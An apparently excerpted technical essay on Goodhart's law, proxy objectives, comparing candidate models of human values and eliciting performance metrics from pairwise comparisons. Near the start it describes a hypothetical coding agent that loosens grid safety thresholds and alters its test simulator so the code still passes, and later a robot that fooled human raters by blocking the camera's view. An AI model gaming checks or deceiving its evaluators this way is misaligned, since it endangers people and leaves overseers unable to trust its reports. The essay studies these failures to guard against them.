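Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping on small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without it, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. In the four-fifths of experiments with no fall to prevent, stopping early could only reduce the true reward or leave it unchanged. They therefore recommend the method when avoiding overoptimisation is essential.

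### How much capability to allow

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare a capable agent with one that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network will fall over and stay there, which is useless but does little harm. An agent must be competent to do serious harm. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes.

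They estimate that the information needed to prevent such outcomes is roughly the number of bits it takes to identify a safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives the designer has to supply because the agent can't bring about most outcomes in its environment. If any given outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the designer has to supply about a million alternatives.

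The calculation assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. An extension allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, but their result assumes that outcomes in the same group are attainable in exactly the same environments. A reward model that generalises across less similar outcomes might need much less information.

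They then prove that a limited agent can do better than an ignorant one even if its proxy contains very little information. Their agent starts from a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing. It maximises λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that starting point, so a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. For any positive number of bits, there is a proxy with at most that much information, and a λ above zero, for which the agent does better than the starting point. The theorem requires finitely many policies and outcomes, and some of the starting policies must sometimes turn out better than others.

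As λ rises from zero, the expected true value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true value among the starting policies. A small λ therefore helps if this covariance is positive, which it can be even for a poor proxy. But the agent gains only while ordinary policies make up most of its choices.

Suppose half the starting policies have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1, and almost all the rest have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0. One policy in a million exploits the proxy, with a score of 10 and a true value of −1.

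| λ | Chance of the exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 54% | −0.29 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.99 |

The agent improves slightly on its starting point at λ = 1 and does far worse at λ = 1.5. The theorem shows that a useful level of optimisation exists for some proxy, but it doesn't establish how large the gain is, whether the designer's own proxy would work, or how she could find the right λ without observing the true value.

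Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's capability also limits how valuable it can be. They suggest that a system might avoid some of this loss by continuing to learn people's preferences while it operates, instead of pursuing an objective fixed in advance.

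## The case for comparing candidate objectives with each other

Most arguments for averaging or caution assume that a true objective exists but the designer doesn't know it. Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, denies that such an objective exists for human values. In a series of posts called *Reducing Goodhart*, he argues that designers can only compare different ways of inferring what people value with each other. He thinks this view makes Goodhart's law a problem they can work on, whereas the usual version implies that they are bound to fail.

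### Several models of one person

Suppose Maya keeps saying that she wants to spend her evenings studying, but most evenings she watches television. One observer concludes that she wants to study but lacks willpower, and another that she wants to watch television but likes to sound ambitious. A system meant to help Maya would have a different candidate objective under each observer's model of her. The two models may predict exactly the same words and actions, in which case watching her for longer won't show which is right. Steiner's own example is a reluctant heroin addict, whom people can describe as wanting heroin or as not wanting it while agreeing on all the data.

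Steiner thinks all inference of human values works this way. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, he argues again that people are collections of atoms that behave like agents only under narrow physical conditions, and that nobody can infer their values without a theory. An observer has to decide which atoms count as part of the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the values to new situations. Different decisions yield different values, and Steiner sees nothing in the physical facts that makes one set the true one.

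Armstrong accepts much of this but defines the true objective as whatever a chosen process infers from observations and explicit assumptions. Steiner would ask him how that process models people, why that way of modeling them is good, and how the process's results compare with those of reasonable alternatives.

Some models are still better than others. Steiner calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to someone predicts a lot of their behaviour without making the model much more complicated. For example, a man's preference for two bananas over one is competent if he reliably takes two, but not if his choice depends on which of two arguments about bananas he read first.

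Sometimes nearly all good models of what people want agree. Trainers once gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought from their pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard rubbish and tear it into smaller pieces. No sensible model of the trainers implies that they wanted a pool full of shredded rubbish, so in this case we can safely speak of what they truly wanted.

Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, cite extensive evidence that preferences have several layers, change over time and form through interaction, particularly with technologies that adapt to their users. This evidence counts against treating values as a fixed target. But Maya could still have definite values this evening, since something that changes can be definite at each moment.

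A commenter on Steiner's posts objects that his examples show only how hard it is to find or define the right values, not whether they exist. Another researcher suspects that values look messy only because nobody has found the right concepts yet. He says biology once looked hopelessly messy to him too, and he describes a competitive market that tracks sellers' reputations as a clean mechanism for getting valuable nails. Steiner replies that such a mechanism works only within limits and fails if, for example, the factory owner becomes too clever.

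A third participant probably has the better reply, which is that even a complete account of how Maya's brain produces her wishes wouldn't tell a system what to do when those wishes conflict, because that is a question about what *should* happen. Someone who believes such questions have objective answers can still disagree with Steiner. But Steiner concedes that any satisfactory method of learning values can be evaluated as if it assigned people a set of true values. His practical advice therefore depends more on designers having no true values to check against than on his denial that such values exist.

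### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual version of the law Absolute Goodhart, in which optimising a proxy makes it diverge from a person's true values. He proposes replacing it with Relative Goodhart, in which making the world extremely good on one interpretation of human values often makes it bad on others. To translate an argument from the absolute version, one replaces "the proxy" with "one model" and "the true values" with "other reasonable models", especially those that come to mind when people talk about what they want.

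All four variants in Manheim and Garrabrant's list can be restated as disagreements between candidate objectives. In the regressional variant, a system picks the evening that scores highest on one model of Maya. This selects partly for what that model shares with the others and partly for its peculiarities, so the evening will usually score lower on the other models. The extremal variant appears when the system picks evenings very unlike ordinary ones. Models that give similar scores to two hours of television after work may give completely different scores to eighteen hours a day.

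The causal variant requires that satisfying one preference helps to satisfy another. Maya wants to understand law and to pass her law exam, and understanding normally leads to passing. A system that steals the exam paper satisfies the model in which she wants to pass but not the one in which she wants to understand. In the adversarial variant, somebody else exploits the model. If a streaming company knows that Maya's assistant infers her wishes from what she watches, it can start the next episode automatically to raise its programmes' scores.

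The absolute and relative versions lead to the same conclusions on simple problems. People can picture every outcome of a game of noughts and crosses, so they know what they want from it, but nobody can picture a whole society or a galaxy that way. People judge the parts they understand by rules of thumb, and Steiner expects these rules to conflict when a powerful system applies them to everything at once.

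### Meta-preferences

Steiner is optimistic because designers can compare models with each other, even though they can't compare a proxy with true values that nobody has. He concludes that everything in the comparison between models is knowable. Designers also have a larger target, since they only need an outcome within the range of values that people could reasonably attribute to us.

They still need to decide which models are reasonable and what to do when those models conflict. Steiner proposes that the system learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how others infer their preferences and resolve conflicts between them. Maya may want others to see her as someone who gives in to temptation, rather than as someone who wants whatever she does. Steiner likes both dancing and the taste of sugar, and finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat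 sugar continually.

Meta-preferences also explain why a process can be objectionable even if none of its results clearly is. Steiner imagines a system that settles every evenly balanced moral question by choosing the answer that leads to the most paperclips. People find each answer as defensible as the alternative, but few would accept this way of choosing.

Steiner acknowledges that the proposal is circular. To infer people's meta-preferences from what they say and do, a system already needs a model of those people. He considers this acceptable because every learner has to start with some assumptions, and designers must at least tell the system to learn the values of humans rather than, say, those of evolution. But what the system ends up learning depends on those starting assumptions, and Steiner lists eliciting and applying meta-preferences among the problems he has not solved.

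Maya's case shows why the problem may be hard to solve. In the model where she lacks willpower, she would probably want an assistant to hold her to her plans, but in the model where she only likes to sound ambitious, she would want it to leave her alone. The models therefore also disagree about how to settle their conflict. "Nothing is unknowable" is true of any particular comparison between two models that designers have written down, but designers can't learn from the data which models to write down or which model's way of settling the conflict to use.

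### Agreement as a safety test

Steiner thinks the meta-preference to keep the world in a state where our preferences still make sense matters more than most for safety. A model of someone's preferences has a *domain of validity*, just as Newton's mechanics works well at everyday speeds but fails near the speed of light. Steiner suggests finding the edge of this domain by comparing many similar models. Designers can trust the models where they broadly agree, and should trust them less as disagreement grows.

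The system that learned the video game Breakout could pursue its score without limit because nothing it could do took it outside the region where a high score means playing well. A system that acts in the real world has far more ways to leave that region, and optimisation gives it a reason to. In Steiner's example, someone makes ten models of their own taste in food. Nine of them rate an unfamiliar meal at 2 out of 10, while the tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. The mean is

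(9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8,

but the median is 2. Suppose all ten models rate the person's favourite ordinary meal at 8. Choosing by the mean leads to the strange meal, and choosing by the median leads to the favourite.

The median discards bad outliers as well as good ones. Suppose nine models rate a peanut curry at 9 and the tenth, the only one that includes the person's peanut allergy, rates it at −1,000. The median is 9, so the curry beats the favourite meal. Steiner recommends giving pessimistic answers more weight than optimistic ones, which is safer. A rule that averages the five lowest scores gives 2 to the strange meal, about −193 to the curry and 8 to the favourite. Taking the minimum is the extreme version of such a rule.

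The agreement test doesn't depend on Steiner's view that there are no true values. He says this caution would make no sense if one of the models were true and we didn't know which, because we should then update on the evidence and average. But models of a person's taste tend to agree near meals the person has tried and diverge elsewhere, so an isolated score of 1,000 is probably a large error, and a Bayesian who believes in a true objective should shrink it heavily. Steiner accepts in a comment that correcting for the optimizer's curse keeps a system close to its training data.

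*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* compares the approach to ordinary science. Researchers study human values as they would any other difficult subject, and don't trust a model outside the range in which they have tested it. The comparison is apt, but agreement between models can't reveal a mistake they all share, and scientists also have experiments that can.

Steiner's position allows for shared mistakes of this kind, since people can be wrong about what a plan will do even if there is no single fact about what they value. He considers such mistakes the most common failure of present systems. In one experiment, people training a robot to pick up a ball approved when it merely placed its hand between the ball and the camera. The trick would have rated badly under every model of their wishes, but they could not detect it from what they saw. Steiner proposes using other safeguards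 to catch plainly bad behaviour, such as tools that help people understand what the system is doing, or expensive inspections. He admits that inspection fails dramatically once people no longer understand the system's actions.

Steiner's answer is weaker when every model leaves out the same value. He can call the omission a failure only by the standard of some other reasonable model, and a designer who hasn't thought of that model can't compare anything with it. Averaging has the same problem when the true objective is not on the list.

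### Does the problem get easier without a true objective?

A commenter argues that Steiner draws the wrong lesson from the theorems about imperfect proxies. They are impossibility results, and such results are stronger when they hold under more favourable assumptions. If optimising a proxy goes wrong even when there is a definite true objective, removing that objective doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

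The logic of comparing candidate objectives with each other is sound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, for example, requires some measure of how good each outcome is, and any reasonable model of what Maya values can provide one. A model in which she values only television is an incomplete proxy when judged by one in which she also values studying. Such results still hold when several models replace the true objective, and they may apply in more cases, because any model can be the standard by which another fails.

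Steiner answered that he was mainly opposing the assumption that people have a utility function by which to score a system, and that the open question is how to discuss misalignment formally without one. His reply does not answer the objection, but designers who hold several models can still calculate before acting that the television plan is terrible under the studying model, and look for a plan that is tolerable under both. The theorems cover systems that optimise one model alone, so the failures they describe do not apply, with respect to these two models, to a plan chosen using both.

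Another objection is that a useful system will often have no familiar options. A commenter points out that the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. Steiner grants that avoiding unfamiliar states could be a serious drawback. But if an optimiser had picked a situation because his judgement behaves strangely there, he wouldn't trust that judgement. He would prefer a system that looked at such options and avoided them. The commenter agrees that options picked this way are very problematic.

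Steiner's definition of the domain of validity also weakens the objection, because it depends on whether the models differ about what is good, and they can agree about a new situation. A new vaccine may be unlike anything people have used before, yet almost every model of their values would rate it as good. The models would differ sharply about a drug that makes people want nothing but the drug. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong similarly describes a continuum from small changes of circumstance to changes in how we understand the world. Sometimes there is one clear way to extend a concept across the change, sometimes several, and sometimes the case is mixed.

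Comparing candidate objectives is a more useful test for new technology, but the results are also harder to interpret. Models built from the same familiar cases may agree about an unfamiliar one only because they share an assumption that is no longer true. Kanwal and Tran describe evidence that adaptive technologies may help form what people value. If they do, a system could pass the test by changing people until the models of them agree. A designer would have to use models of people as they were before the system influenced them, and decide how much weight to give those models against people's later views.

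### Candidates without a common scale

Comparing scores from different models requires a common scale, just as averaging does. Suppose model A represents what Maya says she wants and model B what her behaviour suggests. They score three ways of spending the evening:

| Evening | Model A | Model B | Raw sum | Sum after rescaling each model to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
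| Television | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Dancing | 6 | 70 | 76 | 1.3 |

Television has the highest raw sum, but only because model B uses larger numbers. Rescaling subtracts a model's lowest score from each of its scores, then divides by the difference between its highest and lowest scores. Dancing then has the highest sum, because both models rate it fairly well.

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty face the same problem when someone is unsure which of several moral theories is right and the theories have no common unit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defend *variance normalisation*, which divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation across the options. They argue that it comes closest to giving every theory equal influence. The standard deviations here are 4.1 for A and 41.9 for B, so the totals are about 2.4 for studying, 2.4 for television and 3.1 for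 dancing.

Variance normalisation can give a lot of influence to a model that scores one option far above the rest. If a model scores 100 options at 0 and one at 1, its scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so its top option scores about 10 after variance normalisation, compared with 1 on the 0–1 scale. Giving moral theories equal influence may be fair, but an extreme score for a single strange option is also what a Goodhart failure looks like.

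Both methods let options that nobody would choose affect the result. If we add the option of standing in the rain all evening, which scores 0 on A and −900 on B, rescaling B to 0–1 squeezes its scores for the other three evenings to between 0.9 and 1. Studying then gets 1.9, dancing 1.57 and television 1.0, so studying comes first only because Maya could have stood in the rain. Variance normalisation gives the same answer. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet made a similar complaint about Borda's voting rule, which let comparisons with a third candidate affect the choice between two others.

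No rule escapes every such difficulty. Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that can turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference, sometimes let a third option affect how it ranks two others, or always follow one individual. Amartya Sen showed that using numerical scores doesn't help if the scores aren't comparable between individuals. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from several people's preferences, starts from the result that no perfect rule exists, then covers ways around it, such as scoring rules and restrictions on which preferences can occur.

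A designer could stop irrelevant options from changing the scale by fixing it in advance on a set of ordinary options, much as Liu and colleagues scale their candidate rewards under the baseline policy. But this removes some protection against extreme scores. Suppose every model in the meal example rates ordinary meals between 2 and 8. If the scale runs from the lowest to the highest score a model gives to any meal, including the strange one, the tenth model can add at most 1 to the strange meal's total. The favourite beats it by 9 to 1. If the designer fixes the scale on ordinary meals, the tenth model's score becomes

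(1,000 − 2) / (8 − 2) ≈ 166,

and the strange meal beats the favourite by 166 to 10. She would then have to cap the scores or add a cautious rule.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested a *parliamentary model*, which needs no common unit. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If A and B have equally many delegates and the only alternative to dancing is a coin toss between studying and television, both sides would vote for dancing. It scores 6 for A and 70 for B, while the coin toss has an expected score of 5 for A and 50 for B. They would still vote for dancing if all of B's scores were multiplied by a thousand.

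The bargain depends on what happens if talks fail. If the fallback were worth 0 to A but 80 to B, B's delegates would refuse dancing, and television would be the only evening that left neither side worse off than the fallback. The designer therefore has to choose the fallback and the rules of negotiation. Steiner also doubts that much of this work resembles bargaining. Someone torn between saving several people and not killing one doesn't agree to pull a lever one way for a while in return for pulling it the other way later. Steiner imagines something more like ten thousand overlapping models of a person than a few rival parties.

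If the models overlap, the result depends on how the designer counts them. If she lists ten slight variants of the model that rates the strange meal highly, alongside the nine that don't, the median jumps from 2 to 1,000. She could give near-copies the combined weight of one model, but then she has to decide which models are near-copies.

The median has another flaw. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, propose that if two groups of experts each prefer one option to another, the combined group should prefer it too. The median can break this rule, as with six models of Maya's taste in food:

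| Models | Soup | Stew |
|---|---|---|
| Three based on what she says | 0, 5, 5 (median 5) | 4, 4, 9 (median 4) |
| Three based on what she does | 0, 1, 1 (median 1) | 0, 0, 4 (median 0) |
| All six | median 1 | median 4 |

Each group's median favours soup, but the median of all six favours stew. For numerical models, Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi similarly require the combined output to be a weighted average of the two groups' outputs. Steiner can't dismiss these requirements by denying that any model is true, because they concern only the internal consistency of the method for combining models. He could reply that protection against a score of 1,000 is worth some inconsistency. A designer might limit the inconsistency by using disagreement only to rule meals out, then averaging the models' scores for the rest. She would still need to express all the scores in the same terms, and Steiner considers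 it an open problem how to compare preferences across models that describe the world differently.

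## The case for asking people to compare candidate models

A doctor may be unable to say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, yet know at once which of two diagnostic systems she would rather use. If her choices follow a consistent trade-off, a designer can infer it from them. The designer then does not need to put the candidate objectives on a common scale, because the doctor does the weighing when she chooses between systems.

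Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) developed this idea as *metric elicitation* in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. They assume that the doctor has a hidden performance metric, which serves as the true objective. They recover it by asking her which is better of two classifiers, systems that sort cases into classes such as "cancer" and "no cancer".

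### Classifiers as points and metrics as directions

A confusion matrix records how often a classifier catches a cancer, misses one, clears a healthy patient or raises a false alarm. The share of patients who have cancer doesn't depend on the classifier, so one that catches more cancers misses that many fewer, and one that clears more healthy patients raises that many fewer false alarms. Let TP be the share of all patients who have cancer and whom the classifier flags, and TN the share who are healthy and whom it clears. These two numbers determine the whole matrix, so each classifier can be plotted as a point on a plane with TP and TN as its axes.

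The achievable points form a convex set, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. To reach a point on that line, the clinic can use one classifier for a random share of its patients and the other for the rest. The set is bounded, since TP can't exceed the share of patients with cancer and TN can't exceed the share without it. Hiranandani and colleagues also assume that patients' probabilities of cancer vary continuously, with no gaps or clusters. This rounds the edge of the set, so any straight line that just touches it meets it at a single point.

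A linear metric has the form a × TP + b × TN. Doubling both a and b doesn't change which classifier is best, so only their ratio matters, and we can write it as an angle θ with a = cos θ and b = sin θ. At 0° only caught cancers count, and at 90° only correctly cleared patients do. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is as bad as four false alarms has a = 4b, so θ is about 14.0°.

Each angle has its own best classifier. Flagging a patient whose probability of cancer is p adds a × p to the metric on average, and clearing the patient adds b × (1 − p). Flagging is better when p is at least b/(a + b), which is 20% for this doctor. Increasing the angle from 0° to 90° raises this threshold from 0 to 100% and moves the best point along the upper edge of the set.

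### Seven halvings

Suppose that half of a clinic's patients have cancer and that their probabilities of cancer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Among 1,000 patients, a classifier with threshold t clears 1,000t people whose average probability is t/2, so it misses 500t² cancers. By the same reasoning, it raises 500(1 − t)² false alarms. The search begins with the best classifiers for five evenly spaced angles:

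| Angle | Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 22.5° | 0.29 | 43 | 250 | 422 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 125 | 125 | 625 |
| 67.5° | 0.71 | 250 | 43 | 1,043 |
| 90° | 1 | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |

The doctor couldn't state the figures in the last column, but her choices are consistent with them. She compares each classifier with the next and prefers the one at 22.5° to both neighbours. Because the metric is linear and the set is convex, the metric rises to a single peak along the edge and then falls. The peak must therefore lie between those two neighbours, so the search keeps the range from 0° to 45°.

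The next round divides that range into quarters. The doctor now prefers the classifier at 11.25°, so the search keeps 0° to 22.5°. After seven rounds, the range has shrunk from 90° to 90/128, or about 0.7°, and runs from 13.7° to 14.4°. The designer has learned that the doctor considers a missed cancer as bad as 3.9 to 4.1 false alarms, although the doctor never named a number.

This takes 28 comparisons at four per round. Hiranandani (2021) points out in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* that three per round are enough, which reduces the total to 21.

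### How many questions, and how much noise

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the width in radians at which the search stops, so doubling the precision takes only one more round. They also prove that no other method can beat this rate.

Their model of noise allows the doctor to answer wrongly whenever the values of two classifiers differ by less than some margin, and requires a correct answer otherwise. Each learned weight is then within

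√2 × ε + (2/k₀) × √(2 × k₁ × margin)

of the true one. The constants k₀ and k₁ are lower and upper limits on how densely patients' probabilities lie around the best threshold, and in the example both are 1. A margin of 0.001, equivalent here to about four false alarms per 1,000 patients, contributes up to 0.09 to the error in the weights. Because of the square root, making the doctor's judgement a hundred times finer reduces that contribution only tenfold.

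The square root appears because the metric is nearly flat around its peak, which makes near-ties common. In the third round, the doctor compares a classifier that misses 14 cancers and raises 348 false alarms with one that misses 27 and raises 294. By her standard, they differ by about a fifth of a false alarm. A wrong answer would do little harm, because the search would keep the range from 5.6° to 16.9°, which still contains 14°.

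A wrong answer on a clear pair is worse, because the search never returns to a range it has discarded. If the doctor mistakenly preferred the 45° classifier to the 22.5° one in the first round, the search would keep the range from 22.5° to 67.5°. Even if she answered every later question correctly, it would end near 22.9°. Compared with the best classifier, the one there would do extra harm equal to about 23 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The theorem assumes that no such mistakes occur.

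### Why small errors stay small

Suppose the learned weights differ from the true ones by a vector of length at most ε, and every achievable point lies within R of the origin. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learned and true metrics then differ by at most εR at any achievable point. At worst, the learned metric scores the best point εR too low and the chosen point εR too high, so optimising it loses at most 2εR relative to optimising the true metric. TP and TN add up to at most 1, so R is at most 1.

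A proxy that is nearly right for every policy gives the same kind of guarantee, but designers seldom have grounds for believing that theirs is. Here they do, because a linear metric on a bounded set can't be accurate for ordinary classifiers and wildly wrong for extreme ones. Heavy-tailed errors therefore can't arise, and the guarantee is the same whether the designer searches ten classifiers or a trillion. Further optimisation may still lower the true value slightly, but never to more than 2εR below the best, so the result can't be worse than a baseline that was already more than 2εR below the best.

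In the clinic, R is 0.53. If the designer uses the middle of the final range, the learned weights are within 0.006 of the true ones, and the bound allows a loss equal to 27 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The actual loss would be less than 0.1, because moving a short way along the edge from the peak barely changes the value. The bound does not assume this flatness, so it also holds when the edge has corners.

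### What the guarantee assumes

The argument depends on five conditions:

1. The designer knows every quantity that matters to the doctor and has included it.
2. The metric has the assumed form. A linear metric treats the hundredth missed cancer as no worse than the first, which may be wrong for a clinic that would lose its licence after fifty.
3. The doctor answers consistently, except in near-ties.
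4. The designer can actually build the classifiers she compares, and can search the same set when optimising.
5. The population stays the same. The doctor's weights may hold at another clinic, but a patient whom the classifier gives a 20% chance of cancer may have a quite different chance there.

Without the first condition, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the best classifier found so far misses 20 cancers and raises 320 false alarms per 1,000 patients, for a harm of 400. A new system orders an invasive test for everyone. It misses 10 cancers and raises 160 false alarms, for a harm of 200, but the test seriously injures 100 patients. The doctor considers each injury as bad as a missed cancer, so the system's real harm is 600.

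The confusion matrix has no entry for injuries, so the new system scores better on the learned metric. Even if the weights are exactly right, so that ε is 0 and the formula predicts no loss, the clinic ends up 200 worse off. If the test injured 200 patients, the clinic would be 600 worse off. This is the omitted-attribute problem again, and no number of comparisons between confusion matrices can reveal it.

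Adding a term repairs the bound. If an omitted quantity has weight w, and its level differs by at most Z between any two achievable systems, the loss is at most 2εR + wZ. This helps a designer who knows that injuries are rare under every system she could deploy, but not with a quantity she hasn't thought of, because she can't put a limit on Z.

The doctor might notice the injuries if she tried the systems herself instead of reading their matrices. But her choices would then depend on something besides TP and TN, and the search would infer her preferences incorrectly. If injuries had always risen along with false alarms, it would overestimate how much she minds false alarms. The resulting metric would work until a new system caused many injuries and few false alarms. Hiranandani and colleagues treat comparisons of classifiers and comparisons of matrices as equivalent because they consider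 only metrics that depend on the matrix, not those that depend on other things, such as how easy a classifier is to interpret.

### Ratio metrics and richer ones

Many standard metrics are ratios. The F₁ measure, for example, is 2TP divided by the sum of 2TP and the shares of missed cases and false alarms, so correctly clearing a patient raises it only by avoiding a false alarm. Hiranandani and colleagues extend their method to ratios of two linear functions. These ratios still have a single peak along the upper edge of the achievable set and a single lowest point along the lower edge, where the classifiers give the opposite answers to the good ones.

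One search finds the best point and another finds the worst. The slope of the edge at each point narrows the formula down to one unknown number. Without further questions, a computer then tries values for that number until the formulas implied by the two points are proportional.

The method can recover how a metric behaves without recovering its weights. In a test on 19,020 records, one simulated metric gave caught and cleared cases weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in its numerator. The search returned 0.23 and 0.77, along with a different denominator. The two formulas were still roughly proportional on the achievable matrices along the upper edge, where their ratio averaged 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.09. But in two of the six cases tested, the true and learned metrics had different best classifiers. A metric with the wrong weights may fit one set of achievable matrices but not another.

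Hiranandani's thesis extends the approach to problems with more than two classes, to fairness between groups of people, and to metrics that are quadratic functions of the error rates. These extensions relax the assumption about the metric's form, but the designer still has to decide which quantities the metric includes.

### Tests with simulated and real judges

Even when the judge is perfect, the search can miss the judge's true metric if data are finite, because the edge of the achievable set then has steps and the search can stop at the nearest one. Hiranandani and colleagues simulated judges with 28 linear metrics on two real datasets. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 records, the search missed the true metric by more than 0.02 radians, or about 1°, in 79% of cases. At a tolerance of 0.11 radians, about 6°, it failed in 7% or 43% of cases, depending on how strongly they regularised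 the underlying model. On the larger dataset, the failure rates at the same tolerance were 0% and 7%.

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first test with real people. Ten participants aged 25 to 28 compared classifiers for diagnosing cancer, shown as flow charts and bar charts of outcomes per 100 patients. None reported more than some knowledge of healthcare. A search that halved the range of possible trade-offs five times estimated that participants valued a caught cancer between about 2 and 31 times as much as a correctly cleared patient.

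Each participant then made 15 more comparisons between random confusion matrices. The learned metric matched 73% to 100% of each participant's choices, and above 85% for nine of the ten. In interviews, every participant was sure that a missed cancer was the worse mistake, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing two charts was easier than giving a number for how much worse it was.

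Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline for these agreement rates. A rough calculation suggests how much one matters. The matrices in the test came from a small circle around the centre of the achievable set, so the difference between two of them was equally likely to point in any direction. Two metrics 36° apart should then disagree on 36/180, or 20%, of the pairs. Three participants had weights of about 0.86 for caught cancers and 0.14 for cleared patients. For a perfectly consistent person with those weights, plain accuracy, which weights the two equally, should match 80% of choices, and a rule that counts only caught cancers should match 95%. The learned metrics averaged 91% agreement over the ten participants, so the test shows that people cared mostly about missed cancers but gives little evidence that the search found their individual weights.

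Reading a confusion matrix is also an unnatural way to judge a system. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, show users the predictions of two classifiers on a small set of cases. The classifiers can name several possible classes when unsure, and it is unknown how much a user values a correct but vague answer. In their formula, a pair of classes that includes the right one is worth between 50% and 100% as much as a correct single class.

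The first question tests the midpoint, 0.75. Suppose a precise classifier names the right class in 80% of the chosen cases. A cautious one names it in 65% and gives a pair that includes it in another 20%. The cautious classifier scores 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80, so the two tie at the midpoint, and the user's preference shows which half of the range to keep. On standard benchmark datasets, this procedure converged to the target value after showing few cases.

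The choice of cases largely determines the answer. If the designer shows only cases that the precise classifier gets right, everyone will prefer it, whatever they think of vagueness. The formula also gives every wrong answer a score of zero, but Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out that a user may prefer a vague wrong answer to a precise one, because its vagueness warns that the prediction is unreliable. The search cannot represent that preference and would instead adjust the value it assigns to correct pairs.

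### Asking until the answer no longer matters

Metric elicitation is meant to find the doctor's weights precisely, but a designer may be able to choose well knowing much less. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) start from the set of all reward functions that fit what the user has said so far. The regret of a policy under one of these rewards is how much less it earns than the best policy for that reward. Its maximum regret is its largest regret over the set. They pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret and ask the user more questions to reduce it. If the maximum regret falls to δ, no other policy can be better by more than δ, whichever reward in the set is the true one.

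This can work quickly in the clinic example. Suppose the doctor has said only that a missed cancer is between two and eight times as bad as a false alarm. The designer then asks whether it is at least four times as bad, and either answer narrows the range.

| Range for the ratio | Threshold with the smallest maximum regret | Maximum regret, in false alarms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8, before the question | 0.19 | 30 |
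| 4 to 8, if she says yes | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| 2 to 4, if she says no | 0.26 | 8.5 |

One answer reduces the possible loss from 30 to less than 9. If the clinic can accept that, the designer can stop asking questions, though the ratio is still uncertain by a factor of two.

Regan and Boutilier contrast this rule with choosing the policy that has the best worst-case value. With a ratio between 2 and 8, harm is always greatest at 8, so a worst-case planner acts as if the ratio were 8 and sets the threshold at 0.11. If the ratio is really 2, that choice causes 74 more false alarms than necessary. Minimax regret penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under that reward, so a bad scenario that no policy could improve does not affect the choice.

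However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. The school's ambitious plan scored 9, 8 and 1 on problem-solving, retention and speed, its moderate plan 6, 6 and 3, and its current plan 4, 4 and 4. Their maximum regrets are 3, 3 and 5, so the current plan is the worst choice. If the school also considers a plan of pure drill that scores 0, 0 and 10, the maximum regrets become 9 for the ambitious plan, 7 for the moderate one, 6 for the current one and 9 for drill. Under the rule, the school should now keep its current plan, only because drill was added as an option. The rule also requires all the candidate objectives to be on a common scale, as averaging does.

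Regan and Boutilier ask users whether the reward for a single action in a single situation is at least some number b. A designer can spare users from judging numbers by rephrasing the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Regan and Boutilier mention comparing whole policies as an alternative. Their experiments produced near-optimal policies while leaving much of the reward function unspecified.

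Finding the exact maximum regret is slow because it requires solving an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every combination of situation and action. A faster approximation gives a lower bound on the minimax regret, which is good enough for choosing the next question but not for establishing that it is safe to stop asking. The guarantee also fails if the true reward is not in the initial set of candidates, or if a mistaken answer removes it.

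### Finding the best model once the preferences are known

A designer who has learned the doctor's weights must still find out, from noisy measurements, which candidate model does best by them. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, study how many tests this takes when each test scores a model on several objectives at once. They assume that the designer already knows how to rank models given their true scores, so their work applies after elicitation is done.

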